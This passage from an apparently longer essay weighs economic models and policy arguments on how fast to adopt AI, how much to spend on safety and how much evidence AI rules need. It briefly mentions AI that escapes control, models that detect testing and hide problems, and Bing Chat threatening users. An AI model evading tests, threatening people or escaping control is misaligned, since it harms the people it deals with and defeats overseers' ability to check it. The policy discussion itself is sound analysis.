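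The calculation so far assumes that an unnecessary rule does no more damage than a necessary one. Suppose instead that nobody can repeal an unnecessary early rule and it does a further 3 units of damage. At a risk of 10%, this adds 2.7 to the expected damage from acting now, and the limit on q falls from 63% to 6%. If an expiry date halved the further damage, the limit would be 34%. People who want strict rules early therefore have good reason to make them easy to undo.

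The example simplifies by treating the danger as either real or not and by allowing only one action, whereas a government could take a small step now and a larger one after a warning. Unlike Bostrom's launch-timing model, it also has no separate term for people who die while waiting for better medicine. Anyone applying it to a long halt would have to include those deaths in c, which might then be much larger than 2.

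### Learning from time and learning from use

Economists have built fuller models of how to act while still learning. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may be dangerous. In their model, each industry can keep the old technology or switch to the new one. A disaster may be coming, and each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever happen. If it comes, the new technology starts doing harm in every industry that uses it, and some of those industries can't switch back.

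An industry should switch once the extra output it would gain in a year exceeds the expected loss:

chance that a disaster is coming × yearly chance that it strikes if so × chance that the industry is stuck × loss if it is stuck.

In the numerical example, the first three factors start at 20%, 5% and 50%, which multiply to a 0.5% chance each year of being stuck with a harmful technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20% falls to about 8%, and the yearly chance falls to about 0.2%. The damage in each industry is between one and five times what that industry produces. With these values, the economy should take about 40 years to adopt the new technology fully if the technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

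Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly because it does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when the future will be very rich anyway. This result depends heavily on how they discount the future. At their rate of 4% a year, damage that grows by 2.6% a year is worth about 71 times its first year's amount (1/0.014), while damage that grows by 3.8% is worth 500 times (1/0.002). Much of the additional delay arises because the second growth rate is so close to the discount rate. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefit.

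They also find that companies left to themselves adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. The government could tax its use in each industry according to the harm it might do there. If the government can't set separate taxes, it could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough, and let other industries decide whether to use it.

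This is a good argument for keeping AI out of, say, power grids for longer than out of advertising. It is much weaker as an argument for halting development, because in the model the technology keeps improving no matter how few industries use it. The model also assumes that damage is limited to industries that have adopted the technology, but a superintelligence that escaped control might also harm industries that hadn't.

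In the model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and shows that the conclusions depend heavily on this assumption. He assumes instead that people discover harm only through use, so the more widely they use AI in a first period, the more likely they are to know by the second whether it is harmful.

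Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 4, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. On Gans's assumptions, the best level of use in the first period is then:

| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn | If people learn by use and can stop | If people learn by use but can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Full | Full | 69% |
| 28% | None | Full | 42% |
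| 35% | None | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None | None |

(These figures come from his formula for expected benefits. Two of the thresholds in his January 2024 draft don't follow from that formula.)

If the chance that AI is harmful is 28%, the expected damage in the first period is 1.12, which is more than the benefit of 1. But full use would reveal whether AI is harmful, and there is a 72% chance that people could then go on using it safely. That chance is worth about 0.65 (0.9 × 0.72 × 1), which is more than the first period's expected loss of 0.12. If people can't stop using AI once they have started, they should use it in only some places, to learn without committing everything. An optimist who puts the chance of harm at 20% should then slow down, and a pessimist who puts it at 28% should allow more use than she otherwise would.

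Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can survive and respond to. For those harms, his argument against waiting for laboratory results is convincing, especially because the effects of AI on a school or a social network depend on how thousands of people react to it. The argument fails for an existential catastrophe, because nobody could use what they learned from it.

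People can still learn by using systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. This supports allowing wide use of today's AI while holding back much more capable systems, provided the weaker systems fail in the same ways the stronger ones would. The breach of Hugging Face shows that tests can reveal real problems before release, although models that detect signs of testing may hide other problems.

Gans also recommends paying for research into several designs of AI at once. If the dominant design proved harmful, a regulator could then promote a safer one instead of having to choose between the harmful one and none. He mentions nuclear power, where military needs shaped the choice of reactor more than safety or efficiency did. Such research would make Collingridge's dilemma less severe and would be useful whether harm showed up early or late.

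### How much to spend before anyone knows

Whatever governments decide about adoption, they could spend money now on making AI safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much that spending should be. American agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the population, by Jones's estimate.

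His model has one person, who stands for everyone, choosing between consumption now and spending that lowers the chance of extinction. The main case makes these assumptions:

- The risk is 1%, and it comes all at once after ten years.
- Money could eliminate at most half of it.
- Spending a whole year's national output would eliminate half of the part that money can eliminate.
- Future generations count for nothing.

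The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States, this would be more than $4 trillion a year. If the starting risk is only 0.5%, the best share to spend is 8.3%. If people also value one future generation about the size of today's population, it rises to 29.5%.

Jones doesn't claim to know these values, so he ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. In about a third of the runs, the best level was zero, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it.

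Under his main assumptions about everything else, spending to reduce the risk is not worthwhile if the risk is below about 0.24% over a decade. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction by AI at 0.38% for the rest of the century. Unless they expected nearly two thirds of that risk to fall in a single decade, their estimate would justify no spending under the model. So even in this model, the disagreement about probability can determine whether to spend anything.

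The least certain number is how much the spending would reduce the risk. Nobody has tried to spend trillions of dollars a year on AI safety, and there may be too few capable researchers to use that much money well. Jones's result is weak evidence for spending 8% or 16% of output, but much stronger evidence that a tiny fraction of 1% would be too little for anyone who thinks the risk is around 1% and that safety research works at all.

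The calculation also gives people a reason to worry even if they don't care about distant generations. The $10 million figure, which agencies already use for road safety and clean air, covers only people alive now. Waiting is also harmful in the model because it leaves fewer years in which to do the work. If the danger is 5 years away instead of 20, the best yearly spending rises from 10.2% to 16.9% of output, and the remaining risk is still higher.

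### Which work to do early

Whether safety work is more useful now or later depends on the kind of work, as Toby Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. The main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness. A researcher who spends a decade on one approach to safe AI may find that developers have built something else, that others would have solved the problem anyway, or that better tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

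He gave four reasons for doing other work early:

- **Course setting.** An effort that is heading in the wrong direction wastes less if someone corrects it sooner.
- **Self-improvement.** People who learn a skill early can use it for longer, and the same is true of an organisation that becomes more efficient.
- **Growth.** An hour spent attracting people to a cause early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.
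- **Serial depth.** Some research has to happen in sequence, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before they start the next, so adding people at the end doesn't help much.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. He concluded that people should begin with strategy, training and recruitment and leave most of the specific research until later. This partly supports Hanson, but it still leaves plenty of work to do now.

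Readers of the essay replied that early research also helps show what to do. They argued that a group that only plans will attract people who like planning, and won't discover which problems are hard until it tries some. Ord had already accepted part of this, granting that early research could show whether a risk was credible or make the subject respectable enough for other scientists to take up.

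Ord's advice also depended on how far away the risk seemed. In 2014 he was working from a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), his median for transformative AI is 2038, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the pace of science. By his earlier reasoning, much of the specific research he would once have postponed should now be under way.

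But he doesn't put much weight on 2038. His 80% range for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, and he thinks there is about a one in five chance that it arrives in the next five. He thinks people are very unlikely to resolve this uncertainty until transformative AI is upon them, when only hasty measures will be left. A minister who picks whichever date suits her is like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year.

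This is a strong reply to anyone who plans to wait until the date is clear, but it doesn't show that people should act as if AI will arrive tomorrow. Ord wants governments to prepare more for an early arrival, when the world would be least ready, but he worries that AI safety specialists may already be planning too heavily around one. Founding a research field or training students takes years to produce results, and could be extremely valuable if AI turns out to be fifteen years away. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

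### How much evidence a rule needs

Most of these preparations need nobody's permission, but rules for AI companies need political support, and lawmakers have to decide how much evidence to ask for. In *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and 16 co-authors, including Narayanan, argue that evidence for "highly committal" policies should meet a high standard. If legislators don't clearly understand a risk, they write, a major law against it may do more harm than good.

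Such calls became common during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that many of the people making them were sceptical of catastrophic risk, and took the calls to imply that lawmakers should not address such risks until they know more.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that evidence is indispensable, but they think that requiring a high standard of evidence before acting can stop governments from getting it. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. And a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions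 before it exploded on its tenth.

Industries have also used demands for more evidence to delay rules. Casper and colleagues quote a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and they find similar language in a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047. They also criticise Bommasani's group because five of its members hadn't disclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. The group listed such ties in a later version of its argument. These are good reasons to check who is asking for more evidence, but a demand for evidence can be reasonable even if tobacco companies made a similar one.

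The most useful part of Casper and colleagues' reply is a distinction between two types of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, much as a ban on an ingredient limits what may go into food. Process regulation governs how they do it, much as food law requires nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason, though not always a decisive one, to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing evidence.

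They list 15 measures of this type. Developers would have to register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let outsiders assess them too, document how they would shut a system down, and report incidents. Governments would protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had adopted nine of the measures in full, and the United States had adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety. The California and New York laws came later.

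Documentation matters partly because companies have a reason to avoid it. Lawyers commonly advise them not to put dangers in writing, since an engineer's email about a fault can help someone sue. A company that looks hard for problems may end up worse off in court than one that doesn't. Requiring every developer to look for problems and record them removes the advantage of not knowing.

One objection to process rules is that they may lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded people, which is how a democracy should work. They are right about reports and test results but less convincing about registration, which a government could turn into a licensing system without learning anything new. Kapoor and Narayanan have good reason to worry about governments that keep and extend their powers. A law can reduce this danger by stating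 that officials cannot refuse a registration.

The two groups agree more than they appear to. In the later version of its paper, Bommasani's group also says that officials shouldn't do nothing while evidence is limited. It wants governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harms, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. It also recommends deciding in advance which evidence should lead to which response, a proposal very close to Karnofsky's if-then commitments.

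They still differ over how to decide which companies a rule covers. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds based on computation or cost when the rule only requires paperwork, because at worst some companies do more of it than lawmakers intended. Bommasani's group warns against relying on such measures alone. It also asks how much danger AI adds to what people could already do with existing tools such as search engines. This comparison makes sense for bioweapons, but it is hard to apply to loss of control, because no existing technology could take control from people.

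Neither group settles how strong the evidence for a substantive rule should be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) offers part of an answer by counting modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past cases as evidence, along with observed harms. This broader standard suits existential risk better, because observed harm would come too late. Judgment is still needed, because a simulation's results depend on its assumptions, and people who disagree about superintelligence will probably disagree about those too.

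The worked example gives a rough idea of what better evidence is worth to someone who intends to wait. Increasing the chance of a usable warning is worth p × (e₂ × L − c) times the increase. At a risk of 5% and with the basic values, raising the chance from 50% to 60% is worth 0.24, about an eighth of the action's cost. At a risk of 1%, it is worth about 0.05. Even someone who thinks the danger is remote should therefore be willing to spend a little on reporting and testing, and someone relying on a warning should be willing to spend considerably more.
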